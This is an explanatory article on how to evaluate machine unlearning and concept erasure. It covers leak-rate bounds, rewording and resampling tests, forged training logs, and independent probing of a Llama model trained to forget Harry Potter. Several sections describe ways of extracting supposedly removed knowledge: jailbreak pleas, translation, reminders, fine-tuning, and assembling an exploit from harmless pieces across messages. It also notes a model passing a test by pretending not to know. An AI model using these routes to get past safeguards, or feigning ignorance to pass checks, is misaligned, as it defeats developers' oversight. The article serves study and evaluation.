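# Automating the evaluation of machine unlearning for arbitrary concepts

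## What machine unlearning is and what its evaluation must show

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data, facts or concepts. The model may be a language model or a text-to-image generator; for image generators, researchers also call this concept erasure. The target concept, the one to be removed, can be a person, a cartoon character, a painter's style or a whole field of dangerous knowledge. Many unlearning methods exist, but checking whether one worked is harder and takes a person a lot of work for every new concept. Some researchers have therefore begun to use language models and vision-language models (which take in images as well as text) to do the checking.

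### Why people unlearn

Machine unlearning grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, often called the "right to be forgotten", lets a person ask a company to delete their data. Liu (2024) notes in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* that Google could act on such requests by removing links from its search index. A neural network has no separate entry for each document that could be removed, because training spreads each document's influence over millions or billions of weights.

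Copyright is a second motive. The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) describes how users of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, imitate working artists by putting the artists' names in the prompt. Several artists' copyright concerns led to a lawsuit against Stable Diffusion's makers. Safety is a third motive. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and a method for removing that knowledge.

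Liu sorts these motives into two kinds, which call for different evidence of unlearning. People who want their private or copyrighted material removed from a model may need proof that it is gone. A developer who wants a safer or less biased model can do without a formal guarantee, as developers already do when they release models they consider safe enough.

### Retraining and its substitutes

In the textbook case, an unlearning request comes with a list of training examples whose influence should disappear, called the forget set. The remaining examples form the retain set. A developer can train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone, and researchers use this retrained model as the ideal against which they measure other methods. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict definition of exact unlearning, in which the unlearned model's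 weights must follow the same distribution as the retrained model's, over the randomness of the algorithms. Giving the same answers as the retrained model to a finite list of prompts does not meet this definition.

Retraining takes a lot of compute. A scheme called SISA reduces this by splitting the training data into N parts and training a separate model on each, so that deleting an example requires retraining only one model, which takes about 1/N as much compute. But Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, say such schemes are rarely practical for modern language models because they need a specialised training process and far more storage.

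Even full retraining can fail to remove a concept, because it removes only what the data filter catches, and nobody has a perfect filter for a concept. The makers of Stable Diffusion filtered explicit images out of the training data for version 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours to train. Gandikota and colleagues then ran 4,703 risky prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0, and a nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

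Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and alters its weights, or adds a small part to it, until it behaves roughly as the retrained model would. This takes far less compute than retraining but lacks the guarantee that retraining gives by construction, so the only evidence that it worked comes from tests.

### The methods under test

Six methods recur in the evaluation literature, four for language models and two for image generators.

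Ordinary training raises the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the right answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Gradient ascent lowers that probability on the forget set, in the hope of running the training backwards. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to hold everything else in place, so that the developer minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)],$$

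where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term (with $\lambda = 0$ this is plain gradient ascent).

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that gradient ascent on its own soon wrecks a model. The push on the weights does not weaken once an answer has become improbable, so the weights keep moving until the model produces gibberish. Their remedy, negative preference optimization or NPO, minimises

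$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive constant. As an answer's probability sinks below its original value, that example's pull on the weights fades, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the slide towards collapse is exponentially slower than under gradient ascent.

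Li and colleagues proposed representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which targets the model's internal activations instead of its answers. It trains a few layers so that text from the forget set produces a fixed random vector inside the model, while text from the retain set produces nearly the same activations as before. According to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), RMU can lower scores on the biology questions of WMDP without greatly lowering scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

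Stable Diffusion makes a picture by starting from random noise and repeatedly predicting which part of it to take away, with the prompt steering each prediction. Gandikota and colleagues' method, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, keeps a frozen copy of the generator and compares the copy's prediction with the concept's name in the prompt against its prediction without. It then trains the new model to move the opposite way whenever the name appears:

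$$w = u - \eta\,(v - u).$$

Here $v$ is the noise the frozen copy predicts when the prompt contains the name, $u$ is the noise it predicts without the name, $\eta$ is the strength of the push, and $w$ is the noise the new model learns to predict when the prompt contains the name. The developer needs the concept's name but no images.

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the generator's own weights unchanged and inserts small "erasers" after the layers through which the prompt influences the image. The erasers have 0.37% as many parameters as the generator's main network. *Receler* trains them with the same kind of reversed guidance and penalises any effect outside the region of the image where the concept appears. It alternates this training with optimising adversarial prompts that bring the concept back, and trains the erasers against those prompts too.

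### Two questions, and a pair of gloves

Suppose a company wants to remove Mickey Mouse from its image generator. An evaluator has to check for residual knowledge, meaning that some prompt still produces Mickey, and for collateral damage, such as the model no longer being able to draw Donald Duck, whom the company wanted to keep. Zhang and colleagues call the two properties being tested forget quality and model utility, while Huang and colleagues call them robustness and locality.

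An evaluation must test for both residual knowledge and collateral damage. A test for residual knowledge alone would pass a useless model that answers "I don't know" to everything, and a test for collateral damage alone would pass a model that nobody has changed. Xu and colleagues therefore ask for evidence of little residual influence, enough retained ability, and limited change to whatever was not the target. They want evaluators to set the thresholds for all three before looking at the results.

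A quick check tends to miss both kinds of failure. Residual knowledge can remain accessible through other words. Huang and colleagues warn that a generator may still draw jeeps after losing "car", or respond to "without clothes" after losing "nudity". Collateral damage is concentrated on neighbouring concepts, those close in meaning to the target. Yeats, Hannan and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge*, used ESD to remove Mickey Mouse from Stable Diffusion and found that this damaged Donald Duck, Goofy and Winnie the Pooh more than less similar concepts, so a test on airplanes and tennis players would probably have missed the damage.

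White gloves are a harder case. Yeats and colleagues had a language model write prompts that hint at Mickey without naming him, and one describes little more than a pair of white gloves and black shoes. If the unlearned generator draws the gloves, it is unclear whether they are a remnant of Mickey. If it can no longer draw them, that might be damage, since Goofy wears white gloves too. Somebody has to decide what the request covered, because this can't be settled by measurement.

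Choosing an unlearning method already involves this decision, even if nobody makes it deliberately. ESD, for example, has two versions that train different parts of the network. When Gandikota and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style with ESD-x, which trains the layers that read the prompt, the style disappeared where the prompt named him, and other painters' styles stayed almost intact. ESD-u, which trains the other layers, also removed aspects of Van Gogh's style from many other styles. The researchers recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, where the broader effect is desirable.

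### The measures

Evaluators give the model many probes, each a single test question or image prompt, and then reduce the outputs to numbers. They mostly use five measures.

Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions a language model answers correctly. With four options, random guessing gives 25%, so a model that has lost the subject should score about that.

ROUGE compares a free-form answer with a reference answer by their shared words. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the common version, ROUGE-L, as the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order (other words may come between), divided by the length of the reference. This is a crude measure of whether an answer is correct. If the reference is "Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse in 1928", the answer "Mickey Mouse was created by Walt Disney"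 names the right man but scores only 0.29, because the longest shared sequence has two words and the reference has seven.

CLIP classification uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. The evaluator supplies a list of labels, and CLIP assigns each picture the label that fits best. After ESD had removed Mickey in the experiment by Yeats and colleagues, CLIP labelled none of the images as Mickey Mouse. That result depends on the prompts used to produce the images, and CLIP did label more images as Mickey when the prompts used hints or misspellings. It also depends on the list, because CLIP gives every picture one of the listed labels, even if none fits well.

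Kernel inception distance, or KID, measures how far apart two collections of images are. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, introduced it. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a function $k$ scores the similarity of two such lists. For pictures $x, x'$ from one collection and $y, y'$ from the other,

$$\text{KID} = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)].$$

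KID is near zero when the images in each set resemble those in the other set as much as they resemble one another. Yeats and colleagues compared 30 images of each neighbouring concept from before unlearning with 30 from after, which is a small sample. KID also responds to changes that don't make the images worse, such as Donald Duck appearing in a new pose.

Spearman rank correlation shows whether two rankings of the same things agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, and there are $n$ items without ties, then

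$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

which runs from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order. In unlearning research it can test whether concepts nearer the target suffer more. An evaluator who gives rank 1 to the nearest concept, and ranks damage from the lowest KID upwards, should then see a negative number.

### A concept that nobody has prepared for

These measures work well enough when someone has already assembled the material to apply them to. In new settings, the evaluator has little more than a model and the name of a target concept. Yeats and colleagues, who built a tool that generates tests from a concept's name, write that how to judge the overall effect of unlearning "in novel, general cases is an open question", and that a confident answer often takes great effort. The question remains open. Xu and colleagues, whose survey covers research up to late August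 2026, find that reported outcomes still depend on how evaluators construct the target, which data they retain and which recovery tests they run.

There is no forget set for a concept like Mickey Mouse. Gandikota and colleagues observe that a visual concept may come from a "large and unknown subset" of the training data. Liu makes the same point about artists, who can provide samples of their work but cannot collect every copy and adaptation on the internet. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) asked what a person requesting removal should submit, since an abstract concept is vague and documents vary in quality. They looked for a commercial unlearning service whose practice might answer the question and found none.

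In principle, the retain set is everything else the generator can draw, so the evaluator has to choose what to include, and that choice affects the result. Ren and colleagues report that the measured damage tends to be smaller when the retain set resembles the forget set. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark of questions about invented authors, has a retain set of this kind. Ren and colleagues consider this unrealistic because developers rarely know in advance what people will want removed. RWKU, a benchmark about real celebrities, supplies no retain set for training, so the experiments on it in *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used only the forget set.

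The retrained reference model is also missing, so the scores have no baseline for complete ignorance. *TOFU* can supply one because its questions are about fictional authors. The language model Llama-2-7B had a ROUGE score of 0.36 on these questions before it was trained on text about the authors, and 0.98 afterwards. Complete ignorance on this benchmark therefore corresponds to a score of 0.36, rather than the 0 an evaluator might expect. Nobody has the corresponding figure for Mickey, since that would require a copy of the generator trained without him. It is also unclear what such a copy would draw when given his name, which might be an ordinary mouse or a man called Mickey. Liu raises the same question about a language model with no knowledge of Joe Biden, and adds that several equally plausible behaviours can lead to wildly different measurements.

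An evaluation must also define what counts as part of the concept. Liu asks whether unlearning Biden also means unlearning the colour of his cat, and the white gloves raise the same question for images. A benchmark's designers decide this once, when they write the questions, but an evaluator has to decide it for each new concept. Two evaluators who disagree about the gloves can look at the same images and report different amounts of residual knowledge.

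## What a finite set of tests can establish

Suppose the two evaluators agree that gloves alone don't count and that a picture must show a recognisable Mickey. They then try 300 prompts on the unlearned generator. If even one picture shows Mickey, that proves the generator has residual knowledge of him. If none does, prompt 301 might still produce him. No number of failed probes can prove removal, because nobody can try every prompt.

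A language model can give the right answer by luck, so even a correct answer proves residual knowledge only where luck and general reasoning are unlikely to produce it. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a benchmark of news articles. One question asks which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland, and the answer is 669. A model retrained without the articles to be forgotten still gave 669 in at least one of 64 attempts, and a three-digit number close to 666 isn't hard to guess in that many. Mickey is a safer case, since an image generator is very unlikely to draw him by accident.

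### What 300 clean results are worth

Failed probes still carry information. Let $p$ be the leak rate, meaning the share of all probes of a certain kind that would bring the concept out. If an evaluator draws $n$ of those probes independently and at random, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, any leak rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left standing is the solution of

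$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is $\ln 20$, rounded. If 30 probes find no leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate is about 10%. The bound falls to about 1% with 300 clean probes and 0.1% with 3,000. A single leak among 300 probes raises the bound to about 1.6%.

The bound applies only to the kind of probe the evaluator sampled. Three hundred prompts containing "Mickey Mouse" give no bound for prompts that misspell the name or hint at the character, and those were the prompts that produced more images of Mickey after ESD had apparently removed him. The probes must also be independent. If an evaluator lightly rewords ten questions thirty times each, the results provide an amount of evidence closer to that of ten independent probes than 300. The calculation also assumes that the judge detects every leak.

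A leak rate of 1% may sound low, but people can ask more than once. The chance of at least one leak in 100 independent samples is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63,$$

and in 300 samples it is 95%. A service that handled a million such requests would leak about 10,000 times. A film studio might tolerate a few stray Mickeys, but for someone's home address a single leak may be one too many.

### Asking the same question again

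A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. If unlearning has lowered the right answer's probability to 5%, greedy decoding may never show it, but chatbot users will see it about once in twenty attempts.

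Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, therefore proposed testing the distribution of a model's answers. Their procedure samples $n$ answers to one prompt, scores each for leakage, and computes an upper bound on the chance that the next answer leaks. With yes-or-no scores they use a standard binomial confidence bound, which reduces to the formula above when no answer leaks. For graded scores such as ROUGE, their bound is

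$$\Pr(X > x) \le 1 - F_n(x) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where $X$ is the next answer's score, $F_n(x)$ is the share of sampled answers that score $x$ or less, and $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level. This bound holds for every threshold $x$ at once, but it needs far more samples. If none of 1,024 answers exceeds the threshold, it still allows a 3.8% chance that the next one will, against 0.3% for the yes-or-no bound. Bringing it down to 1% takes about 15,000 samples.

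Scholten and colleagues tried the yes-or-no bound on a version of Llama 2 from which other researchers had removed Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Under greedy decoding the knowledge appeared to be gone, but sampling produced correct answers, and the bound exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. The share of questions that actually leaked more than 10% of the time may be smaller, since an upper bound always lies above the observed rate. In another test, they drew 1,024 answers to a single question from *TOFU*, the benchmark about invented authors. Pairs of unlearning methods with identical greedy scores had very different spreads of sampled scores. For everyday development, they suggest adding twice the standard deviation to the mean score, so that rare but complete leaks worsen a method's score. All of this work uses fixed prompts, which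 they acknowledge as a limitation.

Reisizadeh and colleagues measure what somebody gets by asking the same question $k$ times and keeping the most revealing answer. If $S_1, \dots, S_k$ are the leakage scores of the $k$ answers, their measure is

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right].$$

For a question with yes-or-no scores and a leak rate of $p$, this equals $1-(1-p)^k$, the calculation that gave 63%. The researchers sample 200 answers per question and average the highest score over all possible sets of $k$ answers, which gives a steadier estimate than drawing $k$ answers once. The table shows some of their results on *TOFU* for a one-billion-parameter Llama model. A second model checked whether each answer implied the correct one.

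| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

After NPO, about a fifth of single answers leak, and at least one of 128 answers leaks for three-quarters of the questions. If every question leaked equally often, 16 attempts would have extracted 97.5% of the answers instead of 56%. Some questions must therefore leak often and others hardly at all, which an evaluator can't see from the average leak rate.

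The retrained model's score matters most for interpreting this table. Although that model never saw the forget set, it produced an apparently correct answer to 62% of the questions within 128 attempts. Some *TOFU* questions are easy to guess because they have only two plausible answers. NPO's score of 0.745 is therefore 0.12 above that of a model never trained on the forget set, and an evaluator could not know this without the retrained model.

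RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples answers from the model, adds the leaking ones to the forget set and trains the model against them. Its near-zero score is a good result for anyone who wants the answers never to appear. But a model that had never learned the answers would have produced many of them by chance, so a model that avoids them this consistently doesn't behave like one.

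The leak rate also depends on how the developer configures sampling. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage on *TOFU* hardly grew with more attempts when they restricted sampling to the few most probable tokens. A company can enforce this restriction if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the weights. Scholten and colleagues reduced leakage in their own tests by adding a training penalty that makes answers about the forget set less varied. When Reisizadeh and colleagues tested NPO with this penalty, it scored 0.764 at 128 answers, slightly worse than NPO alone.

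### Asking in other words

Repeating one question can't reveal an answer that the model gives only to a different wording. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, adopted a stricter rule, under which a fact counts as forgotten only if every rewording fails to bring it out. For $N$ facts, their score is

$$J_W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{v} c_{i,v},$$

where $c_{i,v}$ is 1 if a judge model accepts the answer to variant $v$ of question $i$, and 0 otherwise. Several language models write the rewordings. The researchers also try each rewording with three questions from the retain set placed in front of it, because unrelated questions can be enough to bring a suppressed answer back.

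They tested the rule on 100 questions about little-known history, such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, chosen so that guesses would rarely be correct. Using 15 rewordings per question instead of the usual single question raised measured accuracy by 31 percentage points for the original three-billion-parameter Llama model and by up to 29 points for unlearned models. On RWKU, the benchmark about celebrities, nine rewordings added between 6 and 28 points for unlearned models, so single-question tests had missed much of the knowledge that remained in them.

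Under the worst-case rule, the original model answered 76% of the history questions correctly, the RMU model 19% and the NPO model 6%. Gradient ascent reached 0%, but it also reduced accuracy on the retain set to 0%. The researchers' own method, JensUn, reached 0% while leaving retain-set accuracy almost unchanged.

They then trained the JensUn model for 600 more steps on text that overlapped with neither the forget set nor the retain set. Its worst-case accuracy rose from 0% to 27%. Since the new text was not about these facts, the model had most likely kept some of them in a form that none of the rewordings could elicit. When unlearning ran for ten times as long, accuracy recovered only to 8%. This is the clearest evidence here that a model can get a perfect score on a demanding set of probes and still retain some of the knowledge.

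Worst-case scores rise as evaluators add rewordings, so two studies are comparable only if they used similar lists. The judge's errors also accumulate. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of answers, then over 30 independent rewordings it would mark about a quarter of forgotten facts as known.

Average, repeated-sampling and worst-case scores can rank the same models differently. For example, two models might be tested on ten wordings of one question. Model A outputs the secret every time for one wording and never for the other nine, while Model B outputs it 1% of the time for every wording.

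| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over single answers | 10% | 1% |
| At least one leak in 100 samples, averaged over wordings | 10% | 63% |
| Chance that some wording leaks, with one answer to each | 100% | about 10% |

The average shows how often an ordinary user who asks once will see the secret, and B is safer by that measure. An evaluator worried about someone who keeps pressing "regenerate" should use the repeated-sampling score, which favours A. The worst-case score shows whether any wording on the list works, which matters if users share successful prompts.

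### The missing reference model

A retrained reference model would make all these scores easier to interpret, but one rarely exists outside a few benchmarks. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu et al., 2025) points out that a developer who had the retrained model could release it and would not need unlearning.

For companies that train an openly released model further on private data, Miao and colleagues propose using the original model in place of the retrained one, since it was not trained on that data. A language model first picks out the words in each correct answer that carry the information, such as the author's name in a sentence about who wrote a book. The evaluator then compares the probabilities that the unlearned model and the original model assign to those words. These probabilities would differ even after perfect unlearning, because the unlearned model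 was also trained on private data that was not meant to be forgotten. They estimate this difference from similar questions not used in training, and correct for it.

This works only when the model learned the unwanted knowledge in the later training. Stable Diffusion learned Mickey in its original training, so no earlier version exists that can draw well but was never trained on images of him. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) replaces the unknown retrained model with a condition of statistical independence that an auditor can test. Any such test also uses a finite sample, so it can support a conclusion only within some margin of error.

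### Why inspecting the weights doesn't settle it

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an auditor can't prove the deletion of training data by examining the weights either. Training changes the weights in many small steps. Each step computes an adjustment for every example in a small batch and applies the average. Two different batches can produce almost the same average, and so change the weights in almost the same way.

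A dishonest developer can exploit this. Suppose a woman asks a company to remove her photographs. For each batch in its training log that contained one, the company looks for a replacement batch without her photographs that leads to nearly the same adjustment. The edited log now describes a training run that never used her data and ends at the same weights. An auditor who reruns the steps will find that they match, within the small tolerance allowed for rounding errors. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They prove that such replacements exist under certain assumptions about the data and carry out the forgery on standard models and datasets.

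The same weights can therefore result from training with or without the photographs, so inspecting them can't establish which happened. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it ran. They suggest verifiable computation, in which a computer produces a proof that it executed a particular program. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) also says that empirical measures "are not enough alone", and defines an unlearning algorithm as a way of updating the model together with a certificate.

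This argument applies less directly to concepts, because it concerns where the weights came from, whereas a company that wants Mickey removed cares about what the generator can draw. The weights determine whether any prompt produces him, but nobody knows how to find that out by inspecting them. A certified procedure wouldn't guarantee his removal either. Stable Diffusion 2.0, for example, could still generate nudity after its training data was filtered to remove it.

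### Capabilities rebuilt from harmless knowledge

A model might also recover an ability from knowledge that unlearning did not target. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that this limits unlearning as a safety measure. A model that has lost a particular route for synthesising a dangerous chemical may still work out a route from ordinary chemistry, and one that has lost a software exploit may reconstruct it from basic programming. In their view, a piece of knowledge can be fairly localised in a model, while a capability comes from combining many pieces, each of which may be harmless.

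Barez and colleagues argue this from examples and don't say how often it happens. If they are right, the boundary of a dangerous concept is as open to dispute as that of Mickey's gloves, with more at stake. A developer who counts basic programming as part of "software exploits" will ruin the model for programmers, but if the developer leaves it out, the model may still be able to write exploits. Removing knowledge of security flaws can also make the model less safe, because that knowledge helps it avoid those flaws in the code it writes. Barez and colleagues expect developers to redefine the target several times as they discover new ways for the harmful ability to appear.

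If an unlearned model writes a working exploit, the evaluator knows that it has the ability, but not whether the old knowledge survived unlearning or the model rebuilt it. The difference hardly matters for safety, because the exploit works either way. It matters a great deal for privacy, because a lucky guess at someone's bus route is no evidence that the company kept their data. Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning, partly because privacy requests concern specific data that somebody can identify.

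A test made of separate questions can miss forgotten knowledge that a user rebuilds from several answers. Someone could ask for ten harmless pieces of an exploit in ten messages and assemble them, and no single answer would count as a leak. Barez and colleagues therefore want evaluators to check whether forgotten knowledge reappears over longer conversations.

### Where automation could help

Using an assistant model to write and score probes would ease the limits set by scarce labour. Going from 30 clean probes to 3,000 lowers the bound on the leak rate from about 10% to 0.1%, and few people would write 3,000 prompts by hand for every concept. An assistant model can also produce the rewordings that a worst-case test needs, and do some of the more detailed preparation. Miao and colleagues checked 200 of the key words that GPT-4o mini had picked from forget-set answers and found that 97% were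 right.

The bound would then apply to prompts like those the assistant model writes, which may differ from those real users type. If its prompts are very similar, 3,000 of them may also provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent prompts. An evaluator has to choose between estimating a leak rate and searching for a leak. A program that adapts each prompt to the previous answers is more likely to find remaining knowledge of Mickey, but its prompts aren't random draws, so the $3/n$ formula doesn't apply if it finds nothing.

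More probes won't provide the missing retrained model or show which data produced a set of weights. They also can't determine where a concept ends, because that depends on what the person requesting removal wants and what other users are entitled to keep. An assistant model could still list borderline cases, such as white gloves or basic programming, so that someone can decide whether each belongs to the concept before seeing the results.

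## Evaluation by hand and what it costs

People did much of the checking in an early attempt to remove a whole subject from a language model. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make the chat version of Meta's Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books. They had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and phrases specific to the books, each with a generic substitute ("Skyball" for "Quidditch"). They put the substitutes into the text, recorded which words the model predicted, and trained it to make roughly those predictions when it read the original. This took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for Llama's original training.

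### How its makers tested the model

The test needed prompts that someone who had read the books would complete differently from someone who hadn't. Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 instructions, hand-picked examples and 300 random passages from the books, and it wrote a prompt from each passage. One prompt ends with "he felt the scar on his", which a reader of the books would complete with "forehead".

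GPT-4 also graded the completions from 0 to 3. A name or detail unique to the books earned a 3, and wizardry that the prompt had not suggested earned a 2. The "familiarity" score adds 1 for each grade of 3 and 0.2 for each grade of 2, then divides by the number of prompts. Eldan and Russinovich used these grades while choosing training settings, but found GPT-4 inaccurate as a grader and inspected the final model's completions by hand.

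They did a second test largely by hand. They picked 30 of the prompts, looked at the words each model was likely to produce next, and sorted them into generic words and words specific to the books. The score is the total probability of the specific words, averaged over the prompts. For example, the probability of "magic" as the next word after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero.

Familiarity fell from 0.290 to 0.007, or about two explicit giveaways in 300 completions. The score based on next words fell from 0.244 to 0.006, and accuracy on seven general benchmarks dropped by at most 2.6 percentage points. A few leaks remained, such as the model naming Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich considered this something people know from Wikipedia without reading the books. They wrote that they could "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or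 recall Harry Potter-related content".

They also acknowledged that their tests might miss cleverer ways of getting the knowledge out, so they published the model and invited others to challenge it. They compared checking for unlearning to jailbreaking, in which people look for prompts that get round a model's safety training.

### What other people found

Several people took up the invitation. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) describes a search for passages from the books that the model might not have unlearned. The researchers scored passages with both the original and the unlearned model, then compared the scores to select 188 suspicious ones. When they asked the unlearned model to continue these, 5.3% of its continuations closely resembled the real text. The unlearned model also answered some trivia questions correctly.

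Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, needed much less equipment and ran the model on a 2019 iMac. He noticed references to Harry Potter while he was still typing questions to check that the software worked. Two of his ten recorded answers named Harry Potter. In one, the model explained "muggle" as a term from the Harry Potter series, though it credited the books to Terry Pratchett. Two more answers came close to naming it, including one about a villain called "Voldemar Grunther", a name Shostack searched for and found no results.

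He had not read the whole paper before he started, and he thinks this helped. If he had known how many terms the training covered, he would probably have assumed that "muggle" was among them and left it out.

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports another weakness. When asked in Russian who Harry Potter, Dumbledore or Snape was, the model gave basic facts, such as that J.K. Rowling wrote the books, which a model that had forgotten the subject wouldn't know.

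### Eight tests of one model

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the model more systematically in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They first remeasured familiarity, using a later version of GPT-4 as the grader, and the unlearned model scored 0.09. This was 77% below the original model's score, whereas Eldan and Russinovich's figures imply a fall of 98%. The change of grader may explain some of the difference. The table lists the eight tests that followed.

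| Test | What the researchers did | Result for the unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Other languages | Translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian | Familiarity fell in both models and stayed below the original's |
| Jailbreaks | Added a plea for help, such as a story about a grandmother who used to read the books aloud | Familiarity rose modestly |
| Reminders | Put the opening lines of the first book, or a plot summary, before the prompt | Familiarity rose |
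| Further training | Trained both models on 800 or 8,000 sentences from the first three books | With 8,000 sentences, familiarity came close to the original model's starting score |
| Trivia | Asked 1,239 questions, with short answers or two options | Better than the original on short answers, slightly worse on two options |
| Internal activations | Trained simple classifiers to pick the right answer from the model's activations | As accurate as with the original on easy questions |
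| Pretending | Told the original model to act as if it knew nothing about the books | The original's familiarity fell, but stayed above the unlearned model's |
| Related subjects | Measured familiarity with five subjects close to Harry Potter | Lower than the original's on four of the five |

Jailbreaks, reminders and further training all raised familiarity above the 0.09 baseline, so the baseline understated what the model had retained. The result for further training is the hardest to interpret because the 8,000 sentences used make up about a tenth of the series, and some of the familiarity may have been newly learned from them. Measuring how much would require giving the same further training to a model that had never been trained on the books, and no such model was available.

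The trivia results are stronger evidence, because the questions did not teach the model anything. Lynch and colleagues suspect that the familiarity score suited this unlearning method unusually well, because the training had taught the model to avoid words peculiar to the books and the score counts those words. The model can answer a two-option question with just A or B, without using any of them. The short-answer results are harder to explain this way, since an answer such as the name of Harry's owl is a word from the books. It may have mattered more that the training used running text and the test used questions.

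The classifiers show that the activations still carried the information needed to answer easy questions. On harder questions, where the wrong answers were also plausible in Harry Potter's world, the classifiers did somewhat worse with the unlearned model than with the original.

The related subjects were English mythology, Dungeons & Dragons, *The Lord of the Rings*, *The Wizard of Oz* and the making of the Harry Potter films, with 45 to 50 prompts each. Familiarity fell markedly for English mythology and the films. Eldan and Russinovich had warned that their method might remove more than the books and expected further training to repair this, but the seven general benchmarks they used weren't designed to detect damage to knowledge of closely related subjects.

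The model had forgotten something, since its familiarity stayed below the original's in every comparison. But it scored almost perfectly on a measure that its makers had chosen and that rewarded nearly the same behaviour as the training. Broader tests then found residual knowledge and collateral damage. Eldan and Russinovich's limited testing was typical. Of the 17 earlier papers that Lynch and colleagues surveyed, none tested other languages or jailbreaks, and only one checked for side effects on similar subjects.

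A model can even pass a completion test by pretending not to know the concept. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) includes replies from the ordinary Llama 2 chat model, with its weights unchanged, among its examples of correct unlearning. In one, the model writes a nervous giggle and tells Hermione that it has never heard of a device for travelling through time.

### The work behind one verdict

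GPT-4 wrote many of the prompts and questions in these studies. Without such help, an evaluator has to choose the neighbouring concepts, write the probes, decide what counts as part of the concept and rate the outputs, then repeat this work for each new target.

The choice of neighbours can reverse an evaluation's conclusion, because tests on everyday classes can miss nearly all the damage to closely related concepts. In *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025) used Receler, the method that inserts small erasers into an image generator, to remove ten everyday classes, such as golf balls and churches, one at a time. In nine of the ten cases, a classifier recognised 65% to 77% of the images of the other classes, down from 86% to 91% before the removal. When they removed a dog breed, a flower or a bird, the classifier recognised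 at most 6.3% of the images of the five most similar breeds or species.

Thakral and colleagues found these neighbours by generating pictures of every class in a dataset and comparing them with pictures of the target. They could do this for dog breeds because a list of breeds already existed. No such list exists for Mickey Mouse, so a person has to come up with neighbours such as Goofy.

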